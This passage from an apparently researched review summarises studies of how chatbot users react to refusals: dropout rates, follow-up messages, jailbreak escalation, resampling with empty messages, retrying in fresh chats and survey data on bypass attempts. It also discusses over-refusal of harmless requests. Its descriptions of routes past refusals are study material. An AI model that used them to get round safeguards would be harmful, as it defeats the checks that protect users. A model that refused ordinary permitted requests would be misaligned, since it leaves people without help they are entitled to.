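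Refusals are also a small part of ordinary use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that they made up about 2.5% of replies in one large public log and less than 1% in another. Kireyev used the same two logs but focused on requests with some sign of risk, where refusals are more common.

### Comparing refusals with answers to the same request

A company could measure the effect of a refusal by refusing some requests at random. But it would also have to answer risky requests that its own rules tell the model to refuse, and outside researchers can't run such a test. Kireyev relied instead on the randomness in chatbots' replies, which can give one user a refusal and another an answer to the same request. In one log, GPT-4 Turbo received ten identical requests for a story synopsis based on the Disney film *Encanto*. It refused nine and answered one.

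The study has four steps:

1. An AI judge reads the chatbot's first reply in each conversation and labels it as a refusal or not.
2. Kireyev records whether the user then sent another message. Any message counts, even an empty one.
3. Kireyev keeps only the conversations whose opening request scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation tool, which rates how risky a text is. Harmless requests score almost zero.
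4. Software compares the refused requests with answered requests that had similar content and a similar risk score.

To compare content, the software turns each request into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that requests with similar meanings get similar lists. The effect Kireyev wants is a difference between two shares of the users who got a refusal:

effect = share who continued − share who would have continued after an answer

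The logs record the share of users who continued after a refusal. Kireyev estimates the share who would have continued after an answer, using a statistical model that learns from conversations in which the chatbot answered. For one of the nine refused *Encanto* requests, the model predicted a 29% chance that the user would have continued after an answer. That user left, which adds to the estimated loss. The user who got the synopsis also left, although the model had predicted a 37% chance of continuing. This suggests that the predictions for such requests are too high, so the method reduces the estimated loss. After these adjustments across all 36,410 conversations in that set, the estimated effect of a refusal was a drop of 13.4 percentage points in the share of users who continued.

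The method assumes that once content and risk score are equal, nothing else affects both the refusal and the user's decision to leave. This could be wrong if, for example, the lists of numbers miss a sign of a jailbreak attempt that the chatbot detects, and people who make such attempts are unusually persistent. Kireyev calculated that in six of the 13 sets of conversations with usable results, a hidden factor like this would have to make the odds of refusal differ more than threefold between matched requests to overturn the finding. In the other seven, a weaker factor could overturn it.

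The full study covers 354,127 conversations with 15 models, drawn from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a log of a public demonstration site where visitors chose among many models. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Four models appear in two samples, which makes 19 combinations of model and sample. Kireyev judged 13 of them precise enough to use. Most of the other six had too few refusals, but Meta's Llama 2 refused 68% of the risky requests. That left too few answers for comparison, so the strictest models can be the hardest to study this way.

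### How many people leave because of a refusal

A refusal lowered the chance of another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of the 13 combinations and had no clear effect in the other six. In the table, an effect is unclear if its 95% interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, includes zero. Kireyev drew one WildChat sample from general traffic and built another to contain as many risky requests as possible, but analysed only the risky requests in both.

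| Model | Sample | Change in the chance of another message (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
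| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

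Kireyev's figures for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 imply that about 34% of the users would have continued after an answer, while about 17% continued after the refusal. This 17-point drop halved the number who stayed. For GPT-4.1 mini, the same calculation suggests that no more than about 2% would have continued even without a refusal. Refusals could barely lower that number, so the lack of an effect doesn't mean that users took them well.

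For several models, simply comparing refused and answered requests would have exaggerated how much refusals discourage users from continuing. Users of Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to about 3 points once Kireyev compared similar requests. People who send the riskiest requests are less likely to write again whatever the chatbot replies.

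The direction of the effects is more certain than their size. When Kireyev compared only near-duplicate requests, the drop for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 grew from 17.4 points to 30.6, but that calculation used just 330 pairs. When a different AI judge labelled the refusals, six of the seven drops remained clear, though this check treated each conversation as if it came from a different person.

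The estimates for GPT-4o differ between the two WildChat samples, at 7.6 points for general traffic and 2.9 for the risky sample. Kireyev concludes that the effect of a refusal depends partly on who is using the model. That is plausible, but the intervals overlap, so the real difference may be much smaller. The same caution applies to the shrinking effect across the three GPT-4 releases. Users may have become more used to refusals, or different people may have been using the later versions.

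How the model refused may also matter. Among refusals from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the shorter half lowered the chance of another message by 16.6 points and the longer half by 9.6. The intervals for these two estimates also overlap, and longer refusals may offer more help as well as more explanation.

### What people send next

A user who sends another message may still be dissatisfied. For the 13 combinations, Kireyev had an AI judge classify all 3,046 messages that users sent straight after a refusal and a sample of 2,000 that followed an answer. The table leaves out empty messages.

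| Type of message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retries, rephrases or refines the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Escalates in the manner of a jailbreak attempt | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Starts a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complains without retrying | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, closes or makes small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Escalation was three times as common after a refusal as after an answer, and complaints were eight times as common. These differences are clearer than the one in the top row. That row doesn't show that people retry less after a refusal, because after an answer it includes ordinary refinements, such as asking for a shorter version of a story.

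Asking again is also a normal way to use a chatbot. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorted WildChat messages in general and found that 26.5% were retries of an earlier request with feedback, such as what to change, and another 4.8% were retries without feedback. Someone who rephrases a refused request may just be doing what they do after any disappointing reply.

These percentages leave out everyone who stopped writing. Of every 100 conversations that began with a refusal, about 86 contained no further message from the user. In about seven, the user retried or rephrased, and in about two they escalated. About two more contained an empty message, and in most of the rest the user changed the topic or complained. Escalation made up one in five of the messages people typed after refusals, but it followed only about one refusal in 43.

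The judge's escalation category included threats, manipulation, and requests that the model play a character without its usual limits. Escalation can be hard to distinguish from ordinary rephrasing. If the firework user says that Saturday's display has a permit, an AI judge can't determine from the log whether that is true, so it can't tell whether the user is adding relevant context or manipulating the model.

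### The users who sent nothing

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo users seemed noticeably more likely to continue after a refusal, by 8.2 points. But 41% of their next messages were empty and only prompted a new reply. Kireyev spot-checked these conversations and found that the new reply often contained what the model had just refused to write.

These users were resampling, and the product made it very easy. Reading a refusal also took almost no time, since half of GPT-3.5's refusals were no longer than 62 characters. The estimate was +14.3 points for the shorter half of the refusals and close to zero for the longer half. Both intervals include zero, but the pattern is what one would expect if people were sending empty messages until they got an answer.

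The sample contains 29,936 conversations from 10,130 users, whom Kireyev identified by scrambled internet addresses, and 76% of the conversations came from users who had more than one. If one person opens 50 chats with the same request and presses Enter after every refusal, those 50 conversations are evidence about only one person's habit.

Kireyev grouped the conversations by user, which gave an interval from −5.9 to 22.2. Treating every conversation as independent would have narrowed the interval to between 6.0 and 10.3 and made the estimate look clearly positive. Kireyev also compared each refused request only with answered requests from other people. This lowered the estimate from near-duplicate pairs from +7.0 to +1.9 points, with an interval that included zero. The new pairs were less closely matched, which may explain part of the fall. Still, the most likely explanation is that a group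 of persistent users kept resending their requests, not that refusals from GPT-3.5 make people in general more eager to continue.

### Starting again in a new chat

Kireyev measured only what happened within a conversation, so a user who opened a new chat and tried again counts as having left. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) followed requests from one chat to the next to study how WildChat users revise requests for stories. It found 275,635 such requests in the log.

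To find versions of the same request, they split the opening of each request into overlapping three-word sequences. They divided the number of sequences two requests shared by the number that appeared in either, and linked requests that scored at least 0.5. Two requests with 100 sequences each would have to share at least 67. Two researchers checked 100 pairs by hand and agreed with the software every time.

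Deshmukh and colleagues found that for 94.2% of revised requests, the closest earlier version was in a different conversation. Users may therefore do much of their retrying in other chats, which Kireyev's method counts as leaving. But the figure covers all revisions, most of which had nothing to do with refusals. Deshmukh and colleagues also excluded requests under 20 words, so they would have missed someone who typed "try again" in the same chat.

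Refusals made people more likely to resend the same text. Among sensitive requests, 17% of those that followed a refusal repeated the previous version almost exactly within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed an answer. Roughly half of the resending after refusals might therefore have happened anyway. Even when the chatbot has already written a story, people often want another version.

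On average, users who sent a refused request again got past the refusal about 36% of the time. Users who tried both in the same conversation and in a new one succeeded in 28% of their tries in the new conversation and 7% in the old one. This fits the warning in Anthropic's developer guide that a blocked message left in a conversation can cause more refusals. But the users chose where to try again, and they may have used new conversations for requests that were more likely to succeed.

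Deshmukh and colleagues also found that in 83.1% of the groups of linked requests that contained a jailbreak attempt, the first attempt was the request that started the group. They conclude that people usually try a jailbreak from the start instead of turning to one after a refusal. Kireyev's finding that escalation was three times as common after a refusal can still be consistent with this if a few people escalate in response to refusals while many others arrive with a jailbreak text already prepared. The 83.1% may also be too high. If someone rewrites most of a request after a refusal, the new version would share too few sequences with the old one, and the software would count it as the start of a new group.

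Some people revise the same story dozens of times without being refused. Among users who asked for both sexually explicit and other stories, groups of near-identical requests were 1.78 times as large for explicit stories as for others. They were still 1.54 times as large when Deshmukh and colleagues looked only at groups without refusals. So a long series of near-identical requests doesn't by itself show that someone is trying to get past a safeguard.

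### What the logs leave out

A log of what people typed doesn't show what they believed. If the firework user sends the same question twice, they may think that the chatbot can change its mind, that it answers at random, or that the message didn't go through, and the log entry would be the same in each case. A user who stops may have accepted the refusal or gone to ask another chatbot, such as Google's Gemini.

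The public logs also come from unusual users. Kireyev notes that both sites attracted enthusiasts and people testing the models. Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that WildChat may have appealed to people who wanted to send forbidden requests anonymously. Such users probably retry more than someone who asks their bank's chatbot about a loan. Most people also use a company's own app, which may include a button for regenerating a reply and a history of earlier chats.

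The conversations in Kireyev's study date from April 2023 to July 2025, so none involves a 2026 model, and models now word their refusals differently. The 2026 study by Deshmukh and colleagues is a new analysis of WildChat, which covers much the same period.

Karnam and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, instead asked people to donate their own chat histories. European data protection law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them, and 300 participants shared 825,000 interactions with ChatGPT. Karnam and colleagues argue that collections such as WildChat give only limited snapshots of a person's behaviour. A donated history can include all of someone's chats with one product, so it could show whether they returned to a refused request the next day, but not whether they took it to a competitor.

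Their participants also became more willing to follow ChatGPT's suggestions, and conversations in which they did so quadrupled. This matters for how researchers classify users' replies to refusals, because many refusals offer an alternative. If the firework user accepts an offer of general safety advice, a coder could label the message as a new topic, although the refusal led directly to it.

### A banking chatbot in 2017

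*A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies* (Li, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) examined how people coped when a Taiwanese bank's chatbot failed to help them. It covered 17,136 exchanges with 1,685 users, recorded from May to July 2017. The chatbot failed because it didn't understand requests, not because it refused them on safety grounds. It either answered the wrong question or apologised and asked the user to rephrase.

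About 9% of the exchanges failed in one of these ways. The failure rate was 25% when people typed their own words and 0.4% when they clicked a button, because the buttons offered only things the chatbot could handle.

Users gave up on the subject or the chatbot after 65% of the failures, at least for a while. The most common response, at 27%, was to drop the subject temporarily. In 18% of cases, users stayed away from the chatbot for more than ten days. In 13%, they switched to a different subject for at least that long, and in 7%, they left the conversation but came back sooner.

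In the other 35% of cases, people reformulated their message. They rephrased it (9%), added words (7%), repeated it (6%), asked something different on the same subject (5%), removed words (5%) or made some other change (4%). Repetition was rare, which was sensible because a program of this kind that doesn't understand a sentence will usually fail again.

Li, Yeh and colleagues also looked for signs that a user was about to abandon the chatbot. Users had a 15% chance of abandoning it after one failure and a 26% chance after a second in a row. Of the users who abandoned it, 45% left after one failure and 90% after three or fewer. Those who stayed through four failures in a row were less likely to leave after the next one, perhaps because only the most patient users remained.

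Reformulating was another sign that users might leave. Across all failures, they changed the subject more often than they reformulated, but in the final series of failures before they abandoned the chatbot, they reformulated more often. They also tended to repeat the same kind of response, so someone who had just reformulated twice was likely to leave if the chatbot failed again. Abandonment was particularly high when users added an explanation to an earlier message and the chatbot said it didn't understand. More than half of these users then stayed away for over ten days.

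That last result may be relevant to chatbot refusals. A user who mentions the firework permit has tried to deal with the problem, and may find a second refusal more discouraging than the first. But the bank's customers could also use its website, phone line or branches, and the researchers think these alternatives made them quicker to give up.

### Dissatisfied ChatGPT users

In *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) could link people's behaviour to their own explanations. They asked 107 users to pick out disappointing replies from their recent chats and say what they had done about each one. The users submitted 511 replies. After removing unsuitable cases, such as conversations held for fun, they analysed 377 replies from 94 people who had used GPT-3.5.

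Refusals accounted for 27 of the complaints, or about 5%. The most common complaint, at 32%, was that ChatGPT had misunderstood what the user wanted. But refusals bothered people about as much as inaccurate replies did, with average dissatisfaction of 6.4 and 6.5 on a ten-point scale.

Across all types of complaint, users most often responded by spelling out the request in more detail (38% of responses). They did nothing further about the problem in 34% of cases, pointed out or corrected an error in 15%, repeated or barely changed the prompt in 9%, and switched to a different task in 3%. After a refusal, users often stopped trying, but they could also ask for something the chatbot could do. For instance, a user who wanted the latest information and learned that ChatGPT knew nothing after 2021 could ask for the 2021 figures instead.

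When people did respond, they resolved the problem about 58% of the time. But because many did nothing, most complaints remained unresolved. People rated spelling out the request as the most effective response, at 6.0 out of 10, compared with 4.0 for repeating the prompt. People chose their own responses, so these ratings don't show what would have worked for someone else.

Refusals made up 9% of complaints from people who said they knew little about language models, compared with 4% from those who said they knew more. The less knowledgeable users were also more likely to do nothing (39% against 31%) or to repeat the prompt (15% against 6%). Repetition seemed to work less well for them, as they gave it an average rating of 2.4, compared with 5.1 from the more knowledgeable users. Kim and colleagues suggest that experienced users may have a better sense of when repeating a prompt is worthwhile.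 This explanation is reasonable but tentative, since there were only 19 cases among the less knowledgeable users and 16 among the others.

### Students who came back

The studies above mostly cover single conversations or a few months. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, analysed 10,536 messages that 36 American undergraduates exchanged with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024. They tested whether different kinds of exchange predicted how much a student used ChatGPT afterwards. One kind was a "stated limitation", in which ChatGPT said it couldn't do something, such as browse the web or speak from personal experience.

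ChatGPT's statements about its limitations predicted less use in the following week, but also a longer time before the student stopped using it altogether. Ammari and colleagues' explanation is that some students adapted their requests and stayed, while others left. A simpler possibility is that students who use ChatGPT for a long time have more opportunities to run into its limits. With only 36 students, it is hard to separate the two explanations.

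Some users try again after a refusal, and others give up. One student asked ChatGPT to answer a job interview question about why it was qualified to help run a student residence. ChatGPT replied that it had no personal qualifications or experiences. The student then asked how to answer the question themselves, got an outline, asked for a sample answer, and got that too. Another student asked ChatGPT to compare two pages of a colouring book. When it said it couldn't see the images, the student replied "dumbass" and left.

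A third student learned to push ChatGPT, although over wrong answers rather than refusals. Early in a 141-turn conversation about statistics software, the student insisted on an incorrect answer, and ChatGPT reversed itself three times before settling on the student's choice. About a hundred turns later, the student pushed again over a mistyped file name, writing "ur wrong" and sending the same line three times, but ChatGPT did not give in.

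## Why do some users press on and others stop?

An obvious explanation is that people stop when they think a limit is fixed and press on when they think it might give way. To test this, a researcher would have to ask users right after a refusal how likely they thought it was to change, then record whether they pressed on. A short search found no study that did both, so the evidence that beliefs drive persistence is indirect.

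Ammari and colleagues came close to answering this question with their students' chat logs. ChatGPT stated its limitations in about 7% of the turns they coded, and they argue that students soon learned to expect these refusals. Yet one student reworded the interview question, while another insulted ChatGPT over the colouring book and left. If both expected the refusal, that expectation can't explain why they acted differently. The researchers also inferred what students expected from what they typed next, so they can't use those expectations as evidence of why students typed it.

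The student who kept writing "ur wrong" is a slightly better example, because insisting had already worked earlier in that conversation. But the student had also insisted the first time, before seeing it work, so they may just be someone who tends to argue.

### How many people try to get past a refusal

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, asked people what they had done with chatbots. In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 adults, chosen to match the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot at least once a week. After removing careless and ineligible respondents, they analysed 906 weekly users, nearly all of whom used ChatGPT.

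Of the 834 weekly users whose answers to this question were counted, 351 (42%) said that a chatbot had intentionally refused them something. Two-thirds of those 351 (231 people, or about a quarter of all the weekly users) had tried to get it anyway.

Grosse and Ebert's figure of two-thirds seems hard to reconcile with Kireyev's logs, in which about 86% of conversations ended after a refusal. Part of the difference is that they asked whether people had ever tried, so someone who gives up on nine refusals and argues with the tenth counts as having tried. But that doesn't apply to the 186 of the 351 respondents who reported only one refusal. Even if everyone who reported more than one had tried, at least 66 of those 186 (35%) must have tried too.

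Memory may explain some of the rest. A person who shrugged off a refusal may forget it and say it never happened, while someone who spent an evening arguing will remember. The survey answers also include attempts in a new chat, which Kireyev counted as leaving.

Grosse and Ebert asked how people had recognised the refusal, and some gave more than one answer. Of the 351, 57% said the chatbot had shown its policy or terms of use, 45% said it had kept failing to provide the information, and 13% had seen an error. Some of the 45% may have realised that the chatbot was refusing only after asking several times, so they would not have been pressing on in response to the refusal.

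The survey also covers much more than jailbreak attempts, although Grosse and Ebert call everything it covers "jailbreaking". They asked whether people had ever tried to make a chatbot output something it had "intentionally refused to at first". Someone who was refused help with fireworks and then mentioned the permit for Saturday's display would have to say yes. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may often be a better description.

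### What people said they wanted

The 231 people who had tried gave three motives about equally often. They mentioned exploring the chatbot's abilities or boundaries 129 times, fun or entertainment 121 times, and getting specific information 120 times. Because 103 people named more than one motive, users don't divide neatly into three types.

The questionnaire offered only these three motives and "other". Grosse and Ebert added one of them, boundary-testing, after volunteers suggested it in a trial run. There was no option for "I thought it might change its mind" or "it had misunderstood me", though one person wrote in that the chatbot "had interpreted my input incorrectly". A single write-in doesn't show that the belief is rare, since people tend to pick from the answers they are given.

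Another 107 people had met a refusal and never tried to get past it, but Grosse and Ebert didn't ask them why. These people may have thought the limit was fixed, agreed with it, or not cared enough about the answer.

Men were about twice as likely as women to have tried (32% of the men in the sample, 16% of the women). People who rated themselves as good with chatbots tried more often, as did very new and very long-standing users, while age made no clear difference. But when Grosse and Ebert put such characteristics into one statistical model, none of them predicted who would try. They also compared the people who tried with the whole sample, including people who had never been refused. Men may simply have been refused more often, since they more often used chatbots out of curiosity or for entertainment.

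### Going elsewhere

The British survey is more than two years old, and chatbots now refuse differently. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) collected 388 responses from chatbot users in late 2025. Of the 170 answers to a question about the most frustrating limitation, 26 (15%) mentioned censorship or over-refusal. Only hallucination was mentioned more often, in 38 answers.

The 15% is about three times the share Kim and colleagues found, but this doesn't mean that frustration tripled, because Awan and colleagues asked about chatbots in general, not about particular replies. They also recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit, and about 80% of their respondents used chatbots daily.

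Awan and colleagues found that 82% of the people they surveyed used two or more chatbots, though they didn't ask what people did after a refusal. Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, rated its content policy as their main reason for choosing it, but only 26 people answered that question. A user who has another chatbot can abandon a refusal without believing that it is fixed, because asking the other chatbot takes less effort than finding out whether the first can be persuaded.

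### Playing with the limits

Some people try to get past a refusal for its own sake. *Interrogating AI* (Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng, 2025) studied 372 randomly chosen posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum, all written by 9 January 2023, when ChatGPT was about six weeks old. It classed 201 as playful, meaning the exchange served no practical purpose. In 37 posts, people were testing ChatGPT's abilities and limits, and in 27 they were trying to trick it, mostly to get around restrictions.

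The 27 posts are closer to arguing with a refusal than the 37, many of which tested skills such as arithmetic. The 27 make up 7% of the sample, but such attempts probably made up a smaller share of ordinary chats, because people post what they think will entertain others. Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng chose their cut-off date because an update that day brought tighter restrictions, which left less room for this kind of play.

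They argue that people play with a new technology to make sense of it. If so, a user may test a limit to find out whether it is fixed, without already believing either way. Many of the 129 survey respondents who were exploring boundaries may have been doing this.

Overcoming a refusal can also be rewarding in itself. Alex Albert, who collected jailbreak attempts as a hobby, told Fortune (2023) that getting an answer the model would otherwise withhold felt "like you just unlocked that next level". Nanna Inie, who interviewed people about why they attempt jailbreaks, described the practice to PsyPost as "communal limit-testing" because people around the world were sharing screenshots of chatbots' failures.

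### What users learn from one another

A user who has been refused once can read about hundreds of other refusals online. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to study laypeople's folk theories about chatbots. Strangers also share such theories on Reddit.

*Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,292 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 by people who described romantic or sexual relationships with AI companions. About a quarter of the posts were about the companies' rules and moderation, and many of the people who wrote them were confused about what the filters allowed. One asked whether the filter had been "reinforced this month", because it was now blocking even a kiss. Others blamed shorter replies on censorship, or wondered whether a paid subscription would restore what they had lost. Several complained that they couldn't reach anyone at the company,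 so other users may have been the only people they could ask.

These beliefs led some people to leave for a platform with looser rules. Others deliberately tested their companions' limits and consistency, usually after the companions' behavior had repeatedly frustrated them. But 91% of the writers posted only once, so Chang and colleagues could not track whether those who thought a filter had tightened were the ones who gave up.

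*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) describes similar discussions among users of Character.AI, where people role-play with invented characters. Some complained that the filter blocked even a cuddle, while others described scenes that it presumably should have blocked. Users asked one another for ways past the filter, shared what they had tried and showed off results that others admired. Someone reading the forum would learn that the same limit had stopped one user but not another.

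Forum readers may also greatly overestimate how often users get past a limit. Suppose 1,000 people try a request that succeeds 2% of the time. Twenty get an answer, and half of them post about it on a forum. Of the 980 who fail, only one in a hundred posts. The forum then shows about ten successes and ten failures, and a reader may conclude that the request works about half the time.

The most visible posts can distort readers' impressions further. Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng began with the 200 posts with the most comments, but switched to a random sample because the popular posts tended to be about controversial subjects. An ordinary reader probably sees posts more like those in the first sample.

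Albert ran a website where visitors voted on how well each jailbreak attempt worked. Voting gives people an easy way to report that an attempt failed, which a forum lacks. But votes cast before a model update can stay on the page, so the score may reflect a limit that no longer exists.

The audience for such advice is large. A Reddit community devoted to getting around ChatGPT's safety filters had more than 229,000 users when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). That number includes people who only read the posts, and it is unclear how many users became more persistent because of the advice.

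### Four explanations of persistence

People may press on because they think the limit can change, think the chatbot misunderstood them, enjoy testing the chatbot, or badly need the answer. The earlier stopping rule, p × V > c, helps separate these explanations.

Users are more likely to press on if they think the limit can change, because they see a better chance that another try will work. Those who think the chatbot misunderstood them also see a better chance, but only for a message that clears up the mistake. A strong need makes the answer more valuable to the user, and enjoyment makes trying less of a burden. If trying is fun enough, the user will carry on even with no hope of an answer.

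Two people with the same belief about a refusal can behave in opposite ways. Suppose both think the limit is almost certainly fixed, so that the next try has a 1% chance of working, and a try takes five seconds. If an answer would save one of them five minutes, trying again would save three seconds on average, which is less than the try takes, so that person should stop. The other person should continue if an answer would save them two hours, because the average saving is then 72 seconds.

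The explanations do predict different behaviour after the first retry.

| Why the user presses on | What they would probably do | What should stop them |
|---|---|---|
| They think the limit can change | Send the same request again, or try several approaches | Good evidence that the limit holds |
| They think the chatbot misunderstood | Correct the mistake or add a missing fact, once or twice | A refusal that shows the chatbot understood |
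| They enjoy the test | Try requests they have no use for, and continue after a success | Boredom |
| They badly need the answer | Try whatever seems quickest, including another chatbot | An answer from any source |

If the firework user explains that the display has a permit and then accepts a second refusal, they were most likely trying to correct a misunderstanding. A user who gets the answer and immediately starts on a harder request probably enjoys testing the chatbot. Users who need the answer are harder to tell apart from users who believe the limit can change, because both keep going until they get an answer. The two groups should differ in whether they also look elsewhere, but a single chatbot's log doesn't record that.

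The evidence is strongest for enjoyment and curiosity, partly because researchers have asked about them. The evidence for misunderstanding consists mainly of individual accounts, such as that of a man interviewed by Tang and colleagues who mentioned alcohol and got a disclaimer about medical advice. In the British survey, half of the people who had tried to get past a refusal wanted specific information, but they may not have badly needed it. People on the companion forums who moved to another platform in search of the same intimacy are a better example of need.

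People who need an answer may accept an incorrect one. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. A user who keeps asking until a chatbot invents an answer may therefore feel that persisting was worthwhile.

Personality could also affect whether users press on. Nahar and colleagues measured their participants' need for cognitive closure, which is how strongly a person wants a definite answer and dislikes ambiguity. People with a high need for closure gave lower overall ratings to systems that refused. They might press on because an open question bothers them, or they might accept the first answer they find elsewhere. The study didn't measure retries, so its results fit either possibility.

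### How an experiment could separate them

Researchers could give people a task, have a chatbot refuse part of it, and ask them to estimate the chance that another message would succeed. They would then record everything participants did for the next ten minutes, including any use of other websites.

By changing one thing at a time for a random half of the participants, the researchers could test each explanation:

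- If they truthfully said that no message could change the limit, people who had hoped to change it should give up sooner.
- If the chatbot correctly restated the request before declining, people who suspected a misunderstanding should have less to add.
- If the same information was available on a web page, people who needed it should leave, while those enjoying the test should stay.
- If the answer earned a larger payment, people should try harder even if their estimate of the odds stayed the same.

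Asking people about their chances might prompt them to try again, so the researchers should leave the question out for some participants and compare the two groups. Asking afterwards would be worse, because someone whose third try worked may sincerely say they thought all along that the limit could change.

An assigned task would also make need and enjoyment hard to study, because participants may not care about the answer or enjoy the test. The experiment would work better with participants' own requests, although the researchers would then have less control over which ones the chatbot refused.

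## Do reasons and firmness make people accept a refusal?

Accepting a refusal can mean liking it or giving up the request, and either can happen without the other. The firework user may be furious at "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and still close the chat for good. Another user may appreciate an explanation about the danger of explosives but reply at once that Saturday's display has a permit. Experiments with chatbots have mostly measured how people feel about a refusal. Psychologists have studied both feelings and intentions for longer, in research on rules people impose on one another.

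### Certain and uncertain restrictions

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel a threat to their freedom become motivated to restore it, a state he called reactance. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) explains that one sign of reactance is that a forbidden option becomes more attractive. In an early experiment, Brehm and his colleagues told people that they couldn't have a particular record as a gift and had to choose another. They then rated the record they couldn't have as much more desirable.

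Other research suggests the opposite. People often come to accept a restriction by deciding that it is sensible or that they never much wanted what it takes away, which psychologists call rationalisation.

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people rationalise a restriction when it is certain and resist it when they think they might escape it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They’re Stuck With*, Kristin Laurin explained that someone who can't change a restriction is better off giving up, while someone who might overcome it needs the motivation to try, which comes from wanting the restricted thing more.

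In their first study, 76 undergraduates read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing else. A second group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third group read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Everyone then rated how much they supported the lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

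Students who thought the law was certain viewed it more favourably than the control group did. Those who thought it might still fail viewed it less favourably, although this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Both effects appeared only among people who drove often, and in that group they were almost equal in size.

In the second study, 258 American adults read about a ban on using a phone while driving. Some read that the ban was certain, and others read that there was a "quite small" or a "reasonable" chance that officials would vote it down. Compared with the control group, people facing a certain ban said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them, while people facing an uncertain ban said it mattered more. Those facing an uncertain ban reacted about equally strongly whether the chance was small or reasonable.

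Laurin and colleagues tested whether a ban that is certain to take effect sounds like a better idea simply because nobody seems to oppose it. They told half of the participants that the ban would apply in India instead of the United States. If this explanation were right, certainty should have improved Americans' attitudes toward the Indian ban too, but it made no clear difference.

The studies were small, with about 25 people per group in the first and 32 in the second. They measured only attitudes. Nobody had to obey a speed limit or had a chance to evade one, so the results can't show whether people who want a forbidden thing more also try harder to get it.

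### Later evidence

A short search found no direct replication of either study, but some later research tested related ideas. *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* combines survey data from 49,674 people with six experiments on another 4,629. People showed more reactance to planned policies than to policies already in force. This fits the idea that people stop fighting what they can't change, but a shift in what they focus on could also explain it. In a university press release about the research, Becker (2025) reports that people who thought a measure was already in place focused less on their individual concerns and more on society.

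A smaller experiment, *Turning Restriction Into Change*, gives less support. It compared a voluntary environmental initiative with two mandatory versions, one "relative" and one "absolute". Neither mandatory version provoked significantly more reactance than the voluntary one.

The evidence for rationalisation has also become less secure. Laurin and colleagues drew partly on research into cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses a failed attempt to replicate a classic design from that field. This failure is a reason for caution about the two small experiments on speed limits and phones, though it doesn't refute them.

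Research on vaccination shows why feelings and compliance need separate measurements. One paper's title gives its main finding, *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate*. But *Vaccination policy reactance* (Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues, 2021) found that reactance to a COVID-19 vaccine mandate can weaken people's intention to get a flu vaccine or take other precautions. A person could follow a rule but act on their resentment elsewhere. Likewise, the firework user might drop the question but stop trusting the chatbot with anything else.

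A firm tone is also different from a limit that is certain to hold. In *You Must Stay at Home!*, Krpan and Dolan found that commanding messages about COVID-19 made people feel threatened and angry. Laurin and colleagues varied how likely a rule was to take effect, not how harshly it was worded. A chatbot could politely tell a user that no message will change its answer, or order them to stop asking even though the next attempt might well work.

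Polite wording may reduce resentment without making a limit seem less fixed. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) cite earlier studies in which conversational systems provoked less reactance when they used polite or indirect language. Their paper is about chatbot feedback, so the results may not carry over to refusals.

People may also accept a restriction more readily when less attention is drawn to it. In a follow-up paper, *Response to restrictive policies*, Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found that people viewed restrictive policies favourably when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare. A soft refusal may leave the user unaware of a restriction that an explicit refusal would make obvious.

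### What certainty could change for a chatbot user

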